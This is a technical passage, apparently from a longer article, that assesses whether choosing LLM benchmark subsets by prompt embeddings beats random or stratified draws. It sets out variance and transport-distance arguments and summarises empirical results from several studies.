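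An experiment with the driving benchmark Bench2Drive had a result similar to that of the Italian census. Ling and colleagues kept half of the routes and first matched the probe models on success rate alone. The error in success rate fell from 2.3 to 1.9 points, but the error in driving efficiency was 3.1%, compared with 2.7% for a random draw. When they matched success rate, driving score, efficiency and smoothness together, the efficiency error fell to 1.7%.

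A subset chosen from among several random draws is no longer a simple random draw, so the usual standard error does not apply and the estimate is only approximately unbiased. Items with unusual probe results tend to appear in the chosen subset less often. Neyman raised a related objection to a Bulgarian farm survey that favored villages with a typical mix of farms, since such a sample would distort estimates of how much villages differ.

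### Random draws within embedding clusters

A stratified draw can use embeddings without giving up random selection. The evaluator embeds all the items, groups them with a method such as k-means, and draws at random from each cluster in proportion to its size. With clusters of 500, 300, 150 and 50 items, a subset of 100 would contain 50, 30, 15 and 5 items from each, respectively. The subset's plain average is then an unbiased estimate of every model's average on the full pool, even if the clusters are meaningless. If the shares aren't whole numbers, the evaluator can weight each cluster's average score by the cluster's share of the pool.

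This helps because the draw can no longer contain too many items from an easy cluster. If cluster $h$ has $N_h$ items, a model's average on it is $\mu_h$ and the variance of its results there is $\sigma_h^2$, then the total variance of its results splits into two parts:

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\sigma_h^2 + \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}(\mu_h - \mu)^2.$$

The first part is variation within clusters, and the second is variation between them. A simple draw is exposed to both, but a proportional stratified draw is exposed only to the first. If $R^2$ is the second part's share of the total, then

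$$\text{Var}_{\text{stratified}} \approx (1 - R^2)\,\text{Var}_{\text{simple}}.$$

For a draw of 100 items from 1,000 and a model that solves 60% of the pool, this gives:

| $R^2$ | Variance compared with a simple draw | Standard error | Simple draw with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.6 points | 100 items |
| 0.1 | 90% | 4.4 points | 110 items |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3.3 points | 182 items |

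An $R^2$ of 0.1 is therefore equivalent to adding about ten items, and 0.5 to adding about 80. Clusters based on text are unlikely to reach 0.5, though. With two clusters of equal size, a model that solves 60% of items overall would have to solve about 95% of one cluster and 25% of the other. If it solved 75% of one and 45% of the other, $R^2$ would be only about 0.09.

The approximation omits a small possible loss. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) gives the exact gain as a between-group component minus a within-group component, so a stratified draw can be very slightly worse than a simple one if the clusters are unrelated to the results. Otherwise, poor embeddings only waste the effort of computing them. The same formula applies to the common shift if we replace one model's results with each item's average result over all models. Clusters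 that differ in difficulty can therefore achieve part of the reduction in this shift that BestRand gets from its probe models.

Drawing more items from clusters with more variable results could reduce the error further. Neyman showed that the best allocation draws from each cluster in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. But the evaluator would need to know the standard deviations in advance, and they differ from model to model. A wrong guess can make the error larger than drawing in proportion to size alone, which is why Neyman recommended using size alone when a sample's later uses are unknown. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) calls this the conservative choice for the same reason.

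Random selection would also be a small change to methods that already use clusters. If Scales++ took a random item from each cluster instead of the most central one, its weighted average would be unbiased. To estimate a standard error, though, the evaluator would need at least two items per cluster to measure the variation within clusters.

How much a stratified draw gains depends on $R^2$, which varies with the model, the items and how they are grouped. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) tested stratified draws on image classifiers. The savings in labeled images ranged from nothing on one dataset to about tenfold on another, which would correspond to an $R^2$ of about 0.9. But the study grouped images by predicting whether the classifier would be right on each one, using the classifier's output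 on the whole dataset. That was practical because the expense was in labeling the images, whereas an evaluator choosing a benchmark subset wants to avoid the expense of running the model.

Groups based on text can help too. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025), grouping search queries with BERTopic, which finds topics by clustering text embeddings, reduced the variance more than any other grouping tried. Kjorvezir and colleagues used benchmarks' own subject categories instead of embeddings. Their repeated stratified draws agreed well both with one another and with the full ranking of models in 55.6% of cases, compared with 45.8% for simple draws. The simple draws also covered IFEval, which could not be stratified, so the two figures are not fully comparable. Both kinds of draw were equally good at identifying the top five or ten models.

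In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) found that prompts form clusters in embedding space in all 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks they examined. Using such clusters to choose a subset reduces the error only if a model's results also differ between them. In tests of two small models on four sets of security attacks, results within a cluster were often alike, but many of these attacks are near-copies of one another, which makes a high $R^2$ much easier to reach than on a varied set of questions.

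## Do prompts with similar embeddings get similar results from models?

Facility location and sampling within embedding clusters both rely on the assumption that models get similar results on items with similar text. In its strictest form, the assumption limits how quickly results can change across the embedding space. If that limit holds, an evaluator can calculate the largest possible error of a subset before running any model on it.

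### A guarantee for smooth results

Let $y_i$ be one model's result on item $i$, and $d_{ij}$ the distance between the embeddings of items $i$ and $j$. The results are *smooth* (mathematicians say *Lipschitz*) if there is a constant $L$ such that, for every pair of items,

$$|y_i - y_j| \le L\,d_{ij}.$$

In the full pool, each of the $N$ items has a weight of $1/N$. In the subset $S$, the chosen items have weights $w_j$ that add up to 1. We can picture the pool's weights as small piles of sand that we carry to the chosen items until each of them has its full weight. The *transport distance* $W$ is the average distance the sand travels under the shortest plan. The error of the subset is then at most

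$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} y_i - \sum_{j \in S} w_j y_j\right| \le L\,W.$$

To see why, let $\pi_{ij}$ be the weight that the plan carries from item $i$ to the chosen item $j$. The gap between the two averages is the sum of $\pi_{ij}(y_i - y_j)$ over all $i$ and $j$. Smoothness limits the size of each term to $\pi_{ij} L d_{ij}$, and these limits add up to $LW$.

We can apply this to the five invented algebra and geometry prompts from the facility location example. We define distance as one minus similarity and choose prompts 1 and 4. Prompts 2 and 3 move to prompt 1, at distances of 0.1 and 0.3, and prompt 5 moves to prompt 4, at a distance of 0.2. The chosen prompts stay where they are, so the transport distance is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2)/5, or 0.12. If $L$ is 0.5, the subset's score is off by at most 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

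This calculation weights each chosen prompt by how many prompts it represents, so prompt 1 gets 3/5 and prompt 4 gets 2/5. With such weights, the value that facility location maximizes is $f = N(1 - W)$, here 5 × 0.88 = 4.4, so a higher $f$ always means a shorter transport distance. A plain average gives both prompts a weight of 1/2, which forces half of prompt 3's weight to move to prompt 4 and raises the distance to 0.13. The increase would be much larger in a pool where one chosen item represents 1,000 near-copies and another represents 80.

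Sener and Savarese, in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), used a similar argument to decide which images people should label for training an image classifier. Their bound uses the *covering radius* instead of the average distance. The covering radius is the largest distance from any item to its closest chosen item, which is 0.3 in the example. A small radius limits the gap between the classifier's average loss on the labeled images and on the whole pool, apart from a term that shrinks as the pool grows. This is the reasoning behind the k-center rule.

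Sener and Savarese could prove that their loss is smooth because it measures how far the network's predicted class probabilities are from the true ones, which changes gradually as the pixels change. But the constant in their proof includes a factor of $\alpha$ for every layer, where $\alpha$ depends on the size of the network's weights. If $\alpha$ were 2 in a network with 20 layers, these factors would multiply to about a million.

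### Why pass or fail breaks the guarantee

A pass-or-fail result can't change gradually. If a model solves prompt 1 but fails prompt 2, which is 0.1 away, $L$ has to be at least 10. The bound on the error is then 10 × 0.12, or 120 percentage points, which rules nothing out. One such pair in the pool is enough, because the same $L$ has to hold for all pairs.

Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, found that the covering-radius bound is informative for class labels only when every item in the pool has the same label as its closest labeled item. This is true even with a tighter constant than the one in the original bound.

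The same reasoning applies to a benchmark if the two classes are the items a model solves and the items it fails. Let $g$ be the smallest distance between a solved item and a failed one, so that $L$ is at least $1/g$. The bound can be below 100 points only if the covering radius is smaller than $g$. But then every item has a chosen item closer than $g$, so the two must have the same result. The bound is therefore informative only when the weighted score is already exactly right.

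A supporter of embeddings could apply the condition to a model's *chance* of solving each item instead of a single pass or fail. This removes the jumps that occur when a model passes an item on one run and fails it on the next by luck, but small differences in wording can still cause jumps. "Write 84 as a product of primes" and "Write 8,633 as a product of primes" differ only in the number, but the second is much harder to do in one's head (the answer is 89 × 97). A model that overlooks the word "not" will solve "Which of these numbers is prime?" and fail "Which of these numbers is not prime?"

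Embeddings tend to hide differences such as a changed digit because of how they combine the parts of a text. Kjorvezir and colleagues, for example, average the vectors of all the tokens in a prompt. In a 200-token prompt, changing a digit directly alters only one or two of those vectors, although the model may also adjust the others to the new context. Evaluators can test their own embedding model by editing a few prompts and checking the cosine similarity between each original and its edited version.

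Small edits can also change models' results for reasons other than difficulty. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) report in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that Alzahrani and colleagues found minor changes to multiple-choice benchmarks can have a large effect on models' performance.

So there is no useful guarantee for pass-or-fail results. Embeddings could still help if similar prompts get similar results on average. We can measure how often they do.

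### The results of 66 models on neighboring prompts

Kjorvezir and colleagues ran the most direct test. They paired each prompt their independent-set method discarded with the closest prompt it kept, and compared 66 models' results on the two. If embeddings identify redundant prompts, the kept prompt should be a good substitute for the discarded one.

They defined a prompt's difficulty as the share of the 66 models that solve it, and calculated the correlation between the difficulties of the two prompts in a pair. They did the same for random pairs and for random pairs from the same subject category. They also measured *agreement*, the share of models that solve both prompts in a pair or fail both. The table gives averages over many embedding models and distance measures, at the distance threshold they recommend. IFEval has no categories, so some of its cells are empty.

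| Benchmark | Difficulty correlation, random pairs | Difficulty correlation, same category | Difficulty correlation, neighbors | Agreement, matched controls | Agreement, neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| GPQA | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| IFEval | −0.01 | – | 0.10 | – | – |

Prompts with similar embeddings are slightly similar in difficulty. The correlation was positive in 89% of the 631 configurations tested, so it is unlikely to be due to the choice of one embedding model. But on MMLU-Pro, neighbors were hardly more alike in difficulty than two random questions from the same subject, so an evaluator who has the subject labels would gain little from embeddings there. On Omni-MATH, the correlation was more than twice as high with embeddings as with category labels.

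The agreement figures need a baseline for comparison because two prompts can have high agreement without testing the same thing. Suppose 90% of models solve one easy prompt, 90% solve another, and success on one is unrelated to success on the other. Then 82% of models still get the same result on both (0.9² + 0.1²). If half of the models solved each prompt, only 50% would. Grouping prompts of similar difficulty can therefore raise agreement.

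To allow for this, Kjorvezir and colleagues built matched controls. They kept each discarded prompt but replaced its neighbor with a random prompt from the same category, solved by almost exactly the same share of models as the neighbor. For example, if a chemistry question's neighbor is another chemistry question that 40% of models solve, the control would be a third chemistry question that about 40% of models solve. If the neighbor tested the same specific skill as the discarded question, the same models should tend to solve both, so models' results on the discarded question should match their results on the neighbor more often than their results on the control.

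On average, agreement rates for neighbors and controls differed by half a point or less. For each of the six embedding models, the difference was within 1.3 points on every benchmark with categories. At larger distance thresholds, neighbors agreed slightly less often than the controls. So a prompt's neighbor is no better a substitute for it than another prompt of the same category and difficulty.

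Embeddings still have some use because they find prompts of somewhat similar difficulty from the text alone. The matched controls use the models' results to find prompts of the right difficulty, and an evaluator with a new benchmark has no such results. But the controls do rule out the stronger claim that neighbors are interchangeable because the same models solve them.

Larger embedding models did not help much. At the recommended threshold, three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters gave average correlations of 0.10 to 0.23 across the benchmarks, and three small ones gave 0.10 to 0.21. No embedding model was best on every benchmark.

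Embeddings matched people's difficulty ratings better than models' results. On Omni-MATH, the official difficulty ratings of neighboring prompts had a correlation of 0.44, twice the correlation for difficulty measured on models. On GPQA, the correlation was 0.22 for the question writers' ratings but only 0.05 for the ratings by people who checked the questions. A prompt's text seems to reveal more about how hard people expect it to be than about whether models fail it.

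A discarded prompt's closest kept prompt may not be its closest neighbor overall, since the method may have discarded that neighbor too. The closest neighbors might therefore be more alike than the table suggests. But when Kjorvezir and colleagues lowered the threshold, which brings the pairs closer together, the correlations barely changed, ranging from 0.12 to 0.19.

### A rough limit on what clusters can gain

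These correlations allow a rough calculation of how much a draw within embedding clusters could gain inside one benchmark. Suppose an item's difficulty is the sum of a part that it shares with its cluster and a part of its own:

$$\text{difficulty}_i = \text{cluster}_{h(i)} + \text{own}_i.$$

If the parts are unrelated, the correlation between two items in the same cluster is the variance of the cluster part divided by the total variance. That fraction is the $R^2$ of the earlier variance formula, applied to difficulty. With a correlation of 0.10 to 0.21, a stratified draw could therefore remove about 10% to 20% of the variance.

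That would be equivalent to drawing about 110 to 123 items instead of 100 from a pool of 1,000. In the earlier example with many related models, the common shift would fall from 2.9 points to between 2.6 and 2.8.

This is closer to an upper limit than a prediction, because a cluster also contains pairs of prompts that are farther apart than close neighbors, and results on those pairs are probably less correlated. Category labels alone would achieve about half of the gain on Omni-MATH, two-thirds on GPQA and nearly all of it on MMLU-Pro.

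For a single model, the gain is probably smaller still. If two models' results have a correlation of 0.4 across items, as in the earlier example, shared difficulty accounts for only about 40% of the variance in one model's results. Clusters that capture 10% to 21% of that shared part remove 4% to 8% of the total variance, which lowers a standard error of 4.6 points to about 4.4 or 4.5. The clusters might also capture some of a model's own strengths and weaknesses, such as unusual skill at biology, but the matched controls suggest that category labels capture those about as well.

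The calculation assumes a single benchmark. In a suite that mixes easy and hard benchmarks, clusters could separate the benchmarks and remove much more variance. But the evaluator already knows which benchmark each item comes from and can stratify by benchmark directly.

### Shared topics and shared mistakes

Older evidence also shows a weak link. Ailem and colleagues studied four benchmarks, each with the results of 8 to 14 models from 2023 or earlier. They shuffled each model's results among the prompts to see how similar the results on different prompts would be by chance. On all four benchmarks, the real results were more similar across prompts than the shuffled ones, a pattern that similarities in the prompts' text might help explain.

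They then tested whether models' results on each prompt were most similar to their results on the prompts closest to it in embedding space. They found a clear relationship on only one of the four benchmarks, a set of news articles to summarize. For example, a model tended to get similar scores on different articles about the economy. They found no clear relationship on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, two multiple-choice tests of common sense. Ailem and colleagues suspect that the embeddings for these tests mostly reflected similarities between the answer options rather than the reasoning needed to choose among them.

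The fourth benchmark, ANLI, is more informative. A model reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the items were trying to fool a model, and they explained why they thought it had failed. Embeddings of the items showed no relationship with models' results, but embeddings of these explanations did. One group of explanations was about arithmetic, with comments such as "the model might not know math", though the passages in such items can be about completely different subjects.

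This fits the earlier example of fence posts and program loops, where two questions from different subjects can lead to the same mistake. The problem is hard to solve from the text alone because each explanation was written after someone saw a model fail, and a new benchmark would not have any.

The study had limited power to detect a weak relationship. With about a dozen pass-or-fail results per prompt, the measured similarity between two prompts' results is mostly noise. The news articles had graded scores, which carry more information per result, and this may partly explain why a relationship showed up only there.

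### Predicting difficulty from a task's description

Another way to measure how much information a prompt's text carries about its difficulty is to train a program to predict difficulty from the text. When the program uses embeddings, it is more likely to detect a relationship than a search for neighbors is, because training can pick out the parts of an embedding that relate to difficulty and ignore the rest.

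Krsteski and Meyer (2026) tried this in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, using 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks in coding, mathematics, web browsing and other areas. They estimated the tasks' true difficulties from the results of 497 agents, each a combination of a language model and the software around it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each task's description and wrote out its reasoning about the task without carrying it out. The embeddings represent this reasoning, so they could reflect steps the description doesn't state.

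They compared the embeddings with two other kinds of information, the length of the description and *entropy*, which here measures how uncertain a small language model is about each next token of the reasoning. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true difficulty within a benchmark. The first column is for a program trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and the second is for one trained without any tasks from the benchmark being predicted.

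| Information used | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features together | 0.399 | 0.225 |

Embeddings were barely better than the length of the text on familiar benchmarks and worse on an unseen one, which is the situation of an evaluator with a new benchmark. The combined features, which include disagreement between five language models, did much better. But even a correlation of 0.399 accounts for only about 16% of the variation in difficulty, since a prediction accounts for roughly the square of its correlation. The 0.107 for embeddings corresponds to about 1%. (The correlation between neighbors needs no squaring, because it compares two items that each contain the same cluster part.)

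Krsteski and Meyer used a small embedding model and note that a stronger one might change the result. Large and small embedding models performed similarly in the neighbor test, which gives little reason to expect a big improvement, although that test used other benchmarks.

Some causes of difficulty are not in the text. Krsteski and Meyer describe two tasks from SWE-bench Verified that involve Django, a library for building websites. Their program rated both as almost exactly average in difficulty, but agents solved one in 72% of attempts and the other in 9%. An audit by OpenAI discussed the first as a case of *contamination*, meaning that models had probably seen it in training. It found that the description of the second left out necessary information. The same audit found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 tasks that models often failed. No embedding of the description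 could show that a task's hidden tests are faulty or that its solution was in a model's training data.

### Better descriptions of the task

Supporters of content-only selection can reply that a general-purpose embedding is the wrong way to describe a prompt. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tested richer descriptions on four benchmarks for coding agents. They used an item response model to estimate each task's difficulty from past results, trained a regression to predict that difficulty from the task's description, and tested the regression on unseen tasks.

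One description was an embedding of the problem text, alone or with the correct solution. For the other, a language model read the problem, the solution, the tests and the surrounding code, then rated 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge a task requires and how easy it is to verify a solution.

They score the predictions by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

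| Information about the task | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the agent's success rate | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Embedding of the problem text | 0.755 | 0.726 | 0.695 | 0.776 |
| Embedding of the text and solution | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| Ratings by a language model | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Difficulty fitted to all results | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

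Krsteski and Meyer point out that predictions can get a fairly high AUC by separating strong agents from weak ones, even if they contain no information about tasks. On their data, giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUC of 0.715. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty produced 0.806, although this method cannot rank two tasks from the same benchmark.

Ge and colleagues report how well an agent's success rate alone predicts results, which provides a baseline for measuring what the task descriptions add. On SWE-bench Verified, embedding the problem text raised the AUC from the baseline of 0.718 to 0.755, about a sixth of the way to the best possible result. Adding the solution raised it nearly halfway to that result. On GSO, where agents have to make programs faster, using the problem text alone was slightly worse than using no information about the task.

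These results support Yao and colleagues' choice to embed each software bug together with its fix, although adding the solution did not help on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

The gains shrink on a new benchmark. Ge and colleagues trained the regression on three of the benchmarks and tested it on the fourth. On SWE-bench Pro, the AUC was 0.571 using only the success rate of the agent's language model, 0.667 with embeddings, 0.696 with the ratings and 0.913 with the fitted difficulties. They advise treating predictions for a new benchmark as rough first estimates.

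The regression also used past results to estimate which features make a task hard. Without any results, a selector can still cluster items by such ratings, as Scales++ does, but it can't give more weight to the features that affect success most. A possible compromise is to estimate each feature's importance from older benchmarks with public results and apply those weights to a new benchmark. The test on SWE-bench Pro suggests that this would help somewhat, but Ge and colleagues measured how well success could be predicted, rather than the error of a subset.

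### What an agent's behavior adds

Two tasks may also be alike in how an agent works on them. An agent's *trajectory* is the record of its steps, including the files it opened, the edits it made and the errors it ran into. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) embedded these records instead of the task descriptions.

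Like She and Lin, Ayyad and colleagues wanted to track one product through many versions. Their method first groups the tasks by how many earlier runs solved them and gives each group its proportional share of the subset. Within each group, it picks the tasks whose trajectory embeddings are closest to the group's average. Before computing the embeddings, they removed words that give away the outcome, such as "passed", and names that identify the software project.

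They tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, using earlier runs to choose the tasks and later runs to measure the error. Some tests used six runs of the same agent software with different models and settings, and the others used seven runs of five different agent systems. To get more comparisons, they drew 1,000 overlapping sets of 250 tasks and reduced each to 10%, or 25 tasks. They calculated the typical error for each set (the square root of the average squared gap), and the table gives the median across sets in percentage points.

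| How the tasks were chosen | New models, same agent software | Different agent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| Random draw within each software project | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Trajectory embeddings alone, best of 20 variants | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Random draw within groups of past results | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Trajectory embeddings within groups of past results | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Grouping by past results accounted for most of the improvement, reducing the error of a random draw by 32% in the first set of tests and 41% in the second. Choosing by trajectory within the groups reduced the average error by a further 11% and 3%. With subsets of 20% or 30%, trajectories still helped when only the model and settings changed, but not when the whole agent system changed.

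Trajectory embeddings alone also had smaller errors than the random draw, though the table shows only the best of 20 variants, which favors them. One reason for the smaller errors may be that the behavior in a trajectory still indicates difficulty after the obvious words are removed. A simple classifier could predict from the cleaned trajectories whether a run had succeeded, with 76% accuracy in the first set of runs and 80% in the second.

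Grouping by software project, the only grouping that used no past runs, made almost no difference. Ayyad and colleagues did not test embeddings of the bug reports, so their study doesn't show how much better trajectories are than text. Such embeddings would probably group the reports partly by project, since reports about the same software share much of their vocabulary. Ge and colleagues' results on the same benchmark suggest that the reports contain some information about difficulty beyond which project they concern.

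The evidence comes from only 13 runs and one pool of 500 tasks, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other benchmarks. A new benchmark also has no trajectories, and the method needs them from at least one full run. Ayyad and colleagues recommend three or more runs. An evaluator who has those runs also has their pass-or-fail results, which provided most of the gain and need no embedding model.

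## Does choosing by embeddings beat a random draw of the same size?

Direct comparisons of embedding-based subsets with random draws of the same size give conflicting results. Yao and colleagues found much smaller errors with facility location than with a random draw on their suite of 35 benchmarks. Two other papers from 2026 tested facility location and similar rules on one benchmark at a time, and the score errors of their embedding-based subsets were mostly 1.5 to 3 times those of random draws. Since prompts with similar embeddings get only slightly similar results, we might expect an embedding-based subset to do about as well as a random draw, or a little better.

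### Tests on single benchmarks

Kjorvezir and colleagues made the most thorough comparison. For each of four benchmarks, they took the independent set that their recommended settings produce and drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size. They compared 66 models' results on each subset with their results on the full benchmark. The errors in the table are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Items kept | Rank correlation, embeddings | Rank correlation, random | Error, embeddings | Error, random | Random draw with the same error as embeddings |
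|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 116 of 446 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 54 items |
| IFEval | 200 of 541 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 83 items |
| MMLU-Pro | 284 of 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 81 items |
| Omni-MATH | 332 of 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 52 items |

The last column follows from the sampling formula. On Omni-MATH, about 52 random problems would estimate the models' scores as accurately as the 332 problems that the embedding method keeps.

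The methods were much closer in how well they ranked the models. The embedding-based subset fell outside the usual range of random draws only on MMLU-Pro, where its rank correlation was lower than that of at least 95% of them. Random draws within subject categories ranked the models about as well as simple random draws, whether each subject got a proportional share or an equal one.

These four subsets use settings that Kjorvezir and colleagues recommend after seeing how well many alternatives worked. They tested 2,558 configurations, each combining a benchmark, an embedding model, a distance measure, a threshold and a program for finding the largest independent set. For each configuration, they drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size and compared how well the embedding-based and random subsets reproduced the full ranking. The median configuration was at the 15.6th percentile of the random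 draws, so half of the configurations did worse than about 84% of the draws. In 6.8% of configurations, the embedding-based subset was no better than the worst of the 1,000 draws, which would happen about 0.1% of the time if the method were equivalent to drawing at random. The configurations are far from 2,558 independent tests because they all share the same four benchmarks and 66 models, but it's hard to see any sign of an advantage in the results.

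The embedding method did produce a more even mix of subjects. Kjorvezir and colleagues measure this by the entropy of the category shares, scaled so that it is 1 when every category has the same share:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} q_c \ln q_c,$$

where $q_c$ is the share of category $c$ and $C$ is the number of categories. Two categories with shares of 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.47. On GPQA, the entropy was 0.974 for the embedding-based subset and 0.936 for the average random draw. The embedding-based subsets were more balanced than 96% of random draws on GPQA, 92% on MMLU-Pro and over 99% on Omni-MATH, and the method needed no category labels to do this.

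A more even mix of subjects doesn't help to reproduce the full score, and entropy can stay almost the same when the mix changes a lot. On MMLU-Pro, entropy is 0.975 for the full set and 0.978 for the subset, although the share of mathematics roughly halves and the share of biology roughly doubles. Swapping the shares of two subjects doesn't change the entropy, but it changes the score of any model that is better at one than the other.

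### Heavier pruning and other selection rules

The method keeps fewer prompts when the distance threshold is higher. Averaged over the configurations, a threshold at the 10th percentile of distances kept 231 prompts and gave a rank correlation of 0.978, while one at the 95th percentile kept 11 prompts and gave a correlation of 0.672.

Much of this loss comes from having fewer items, since random draws get worse too. The next table compares choosing by embeddings with random draws at mild and heavy pruning. For the errors, mild pruning means the 10th and 20th percentiles and heavy pruning means the 90th and 95th. For the overlaps, mild pruning means the 10th percentile and heavy pruning means the 95th. The overlap is the number of models on both top lists divided by the number on at least one, so two top-five lists with four models in common have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67.

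| | Embeddings, mild | Random, mild | Embeddings, heavy | Random, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in scores (points) | 3.5 | 2.4 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Overlap of the top 5 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Overlap of the top 10 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The random draw was ahead in every comparison, though not by much under heavy pruning, where neither kind of subset is good enough to pick out the best models. Heavy pruning also lowered the average official difficulty of Omni-MATH's problems from 4.9 to between 4.3 and 4.6, which would tend to raise every model's score.

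Other embedding-based rules were no better at ranking. Kjorvezir and colleagues had each rule choose as many items as their own method did at the 20th percentile. The average rank correlations were 0.982 for k-center, 0.983 for both the independent set and SemDeDup (a method for removing near-duplicates), 0.984 for k-means and 0.987 for k-medoids, compared with 0.986 for the random draw. K-means and k-medoids had lower score errors than the independent set, perhaps because they choose central items and do less to keep them apart.

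### Four content-only methods on 12 benchmarks

In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling and colleagues tested facility location, the independent-set method and two other content-only rules on 12 text benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA and IFEval. One, Coverage, starts with a random prompt and repeatedly adds the prompt farthest from its latest pick. The other, Agreement, passes each prompt through eight attention heads, the parts of a network that set how much weight each word gets, and keeps the prompts on which the weights vary most.

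No method in this test used model scores to choose its items or settings. For facility location, Ling and colleagues tried six neighborhood sizes, from 0.1 to 100 times the standard one, and kept the one that covered the embedding space best. For the independent set, they adjusted the threshold until the method could supply the required number of items. Agreement embedded only the first 64 tokens of each prompt, using a multilingual version of BERT. The other three methods used Sentence-BERT, a small embedding model that represents each prompt as 384 numbers. Every method estimated the full score with a plain average. The table shows the average errors in percentage points for subsets of different relative sizes.

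| Method | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 6.18 | 3.83 | 2.63 | 1.76 | 0.88 |
| Facility location | 8.41 | 5.68 | 5.58 | 4.15 | 1.78 |
| Independent set | 9.71 | 7.27 | 5.70 | 4.30 | 2.70 |
| Agreement | 9.28 | 7.64 | 5.69 | 4.38 | 2.00 |
| Coverage | 7.82 | 6.16 | 6.18 | 5.30 | 2.09 |

A random 5% of a benchmark gave a smaller error than the 20% that facility location chose. The gap also widened as the subsets grew from 2% to 20%, with the random draw's error falling by 72% and facility location's by only 51%. If facility location's extra error were due to chance, it should have shrunk about as fast as the random draw's error. A lopsided mix of items is a more likely cause, because it can persist until the subset includes most of the pool.

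With 20% of the items, the error varied much more across benchmarks for facility location (a standard deviation of 3.1 points) than for the random draw (0.9 points). The random draw's error ranged from 0.65 points on MMLU to 3.12 on GPQA. Ling and colleagues also charted the errors on six of the benchmarks. BestRand, their method of picking the best of many random draws with a few probe models, had the lowest error on five of them. On GPQA its error was 3.00 points, nearly tied for the lowest, so a content-only method probably had a slightly lower error there than both BestRand and the random draw.

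Kjorvezir and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter embedding model for their recommended subsets, and those also had larger errors than random draws. The poor results may therefore not be due only to Sentence-BERT being a weak embedding model. Yao and colleagues embedded the reference answers, which neither of these tests did, and that difference could still matter.

### Why spreading items out shifts the average

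To see where the extra error comes from, we can divide the pool into regions of similar prompts. Let region $r$ have a share $P_r$ of the pool and a share $Q_r$ of the subset. A model's average is $\mu_r$ on all the items in the region and $m_r$ on the chosen ones. The error of the plain average is then

$$\sum_r Q_r m_r - \sum_r P_r \mu_r = \sum_r (Q_r - P_r)\,\mu_r + \sum_r Q_r (m_r - \mu_r).$$

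The sum with $Q_r - P_r$ is the error from the wrong mix of regions. The sum with $m_r - \mu_r$ is the error from chosen items that are easier or harder than the rest of their region. In a random draw, both are zero on average. A rule that spreads items out takes too few from crowded regions and too many from sparse ones, so the error from the mix does not average to zero unless the model does equally well in both kinds of region.

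Suppose a pool has 800 items in crowded regions, where a model solves 70%, and 200 scattered items, where it solves 40%. Its score on the whole pool is 64%. A rule that forbids close neighbors might keep 100 of the crowded items and all 200 scattered ones. If the 100 crowded items are typical, the model scores 50% on this subset, 14 points too low. If the scattered items were easier than the crowded ones, the subset score would be too high instead.

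Weighting each chosen item by the number of items it represents would correct the mix. In the example, each crowded item gets a weight of 8 and each scattered item a weight of 1, so the estimate becomes (800 × 70% + 200 × 40%)/1000, or 64%.

Weighting doesn't help if the chosen items are unusual for their region. An independent-set method tends to favor prompts with few neighbors, which are at the edges of crowded regions. If the model solved only 60% of those edge prompts, the weighted estimate would be 56%, still 8 points too low. Facility location tends to favor central items instead. Drawing at random within each cluster would avoid both problems.

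Weighting also makes the estimate depend heavily on a few items. Even if the 100 crowded items in the example were chosen at random, the weighted estimate would have a standard error of 3.4 points, compared with 2.3 points for a simple random draw of 300 items from the same pool. A subset that spreads its items out is therefore inefficient for estimating an average, even after we correct its bias.

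Kjorvezir et al. and Ling et al. used plain averages for the embedding-based subsets, so their results probably overstate the errors such subsets would have with suitable weights. Evidence on weighted subsets is limited, but Scales++, which uses such weights, seems to have been about as accurate as a random draw. This fits the example, since weighting can remove a large bias without making the method better than a random draw.

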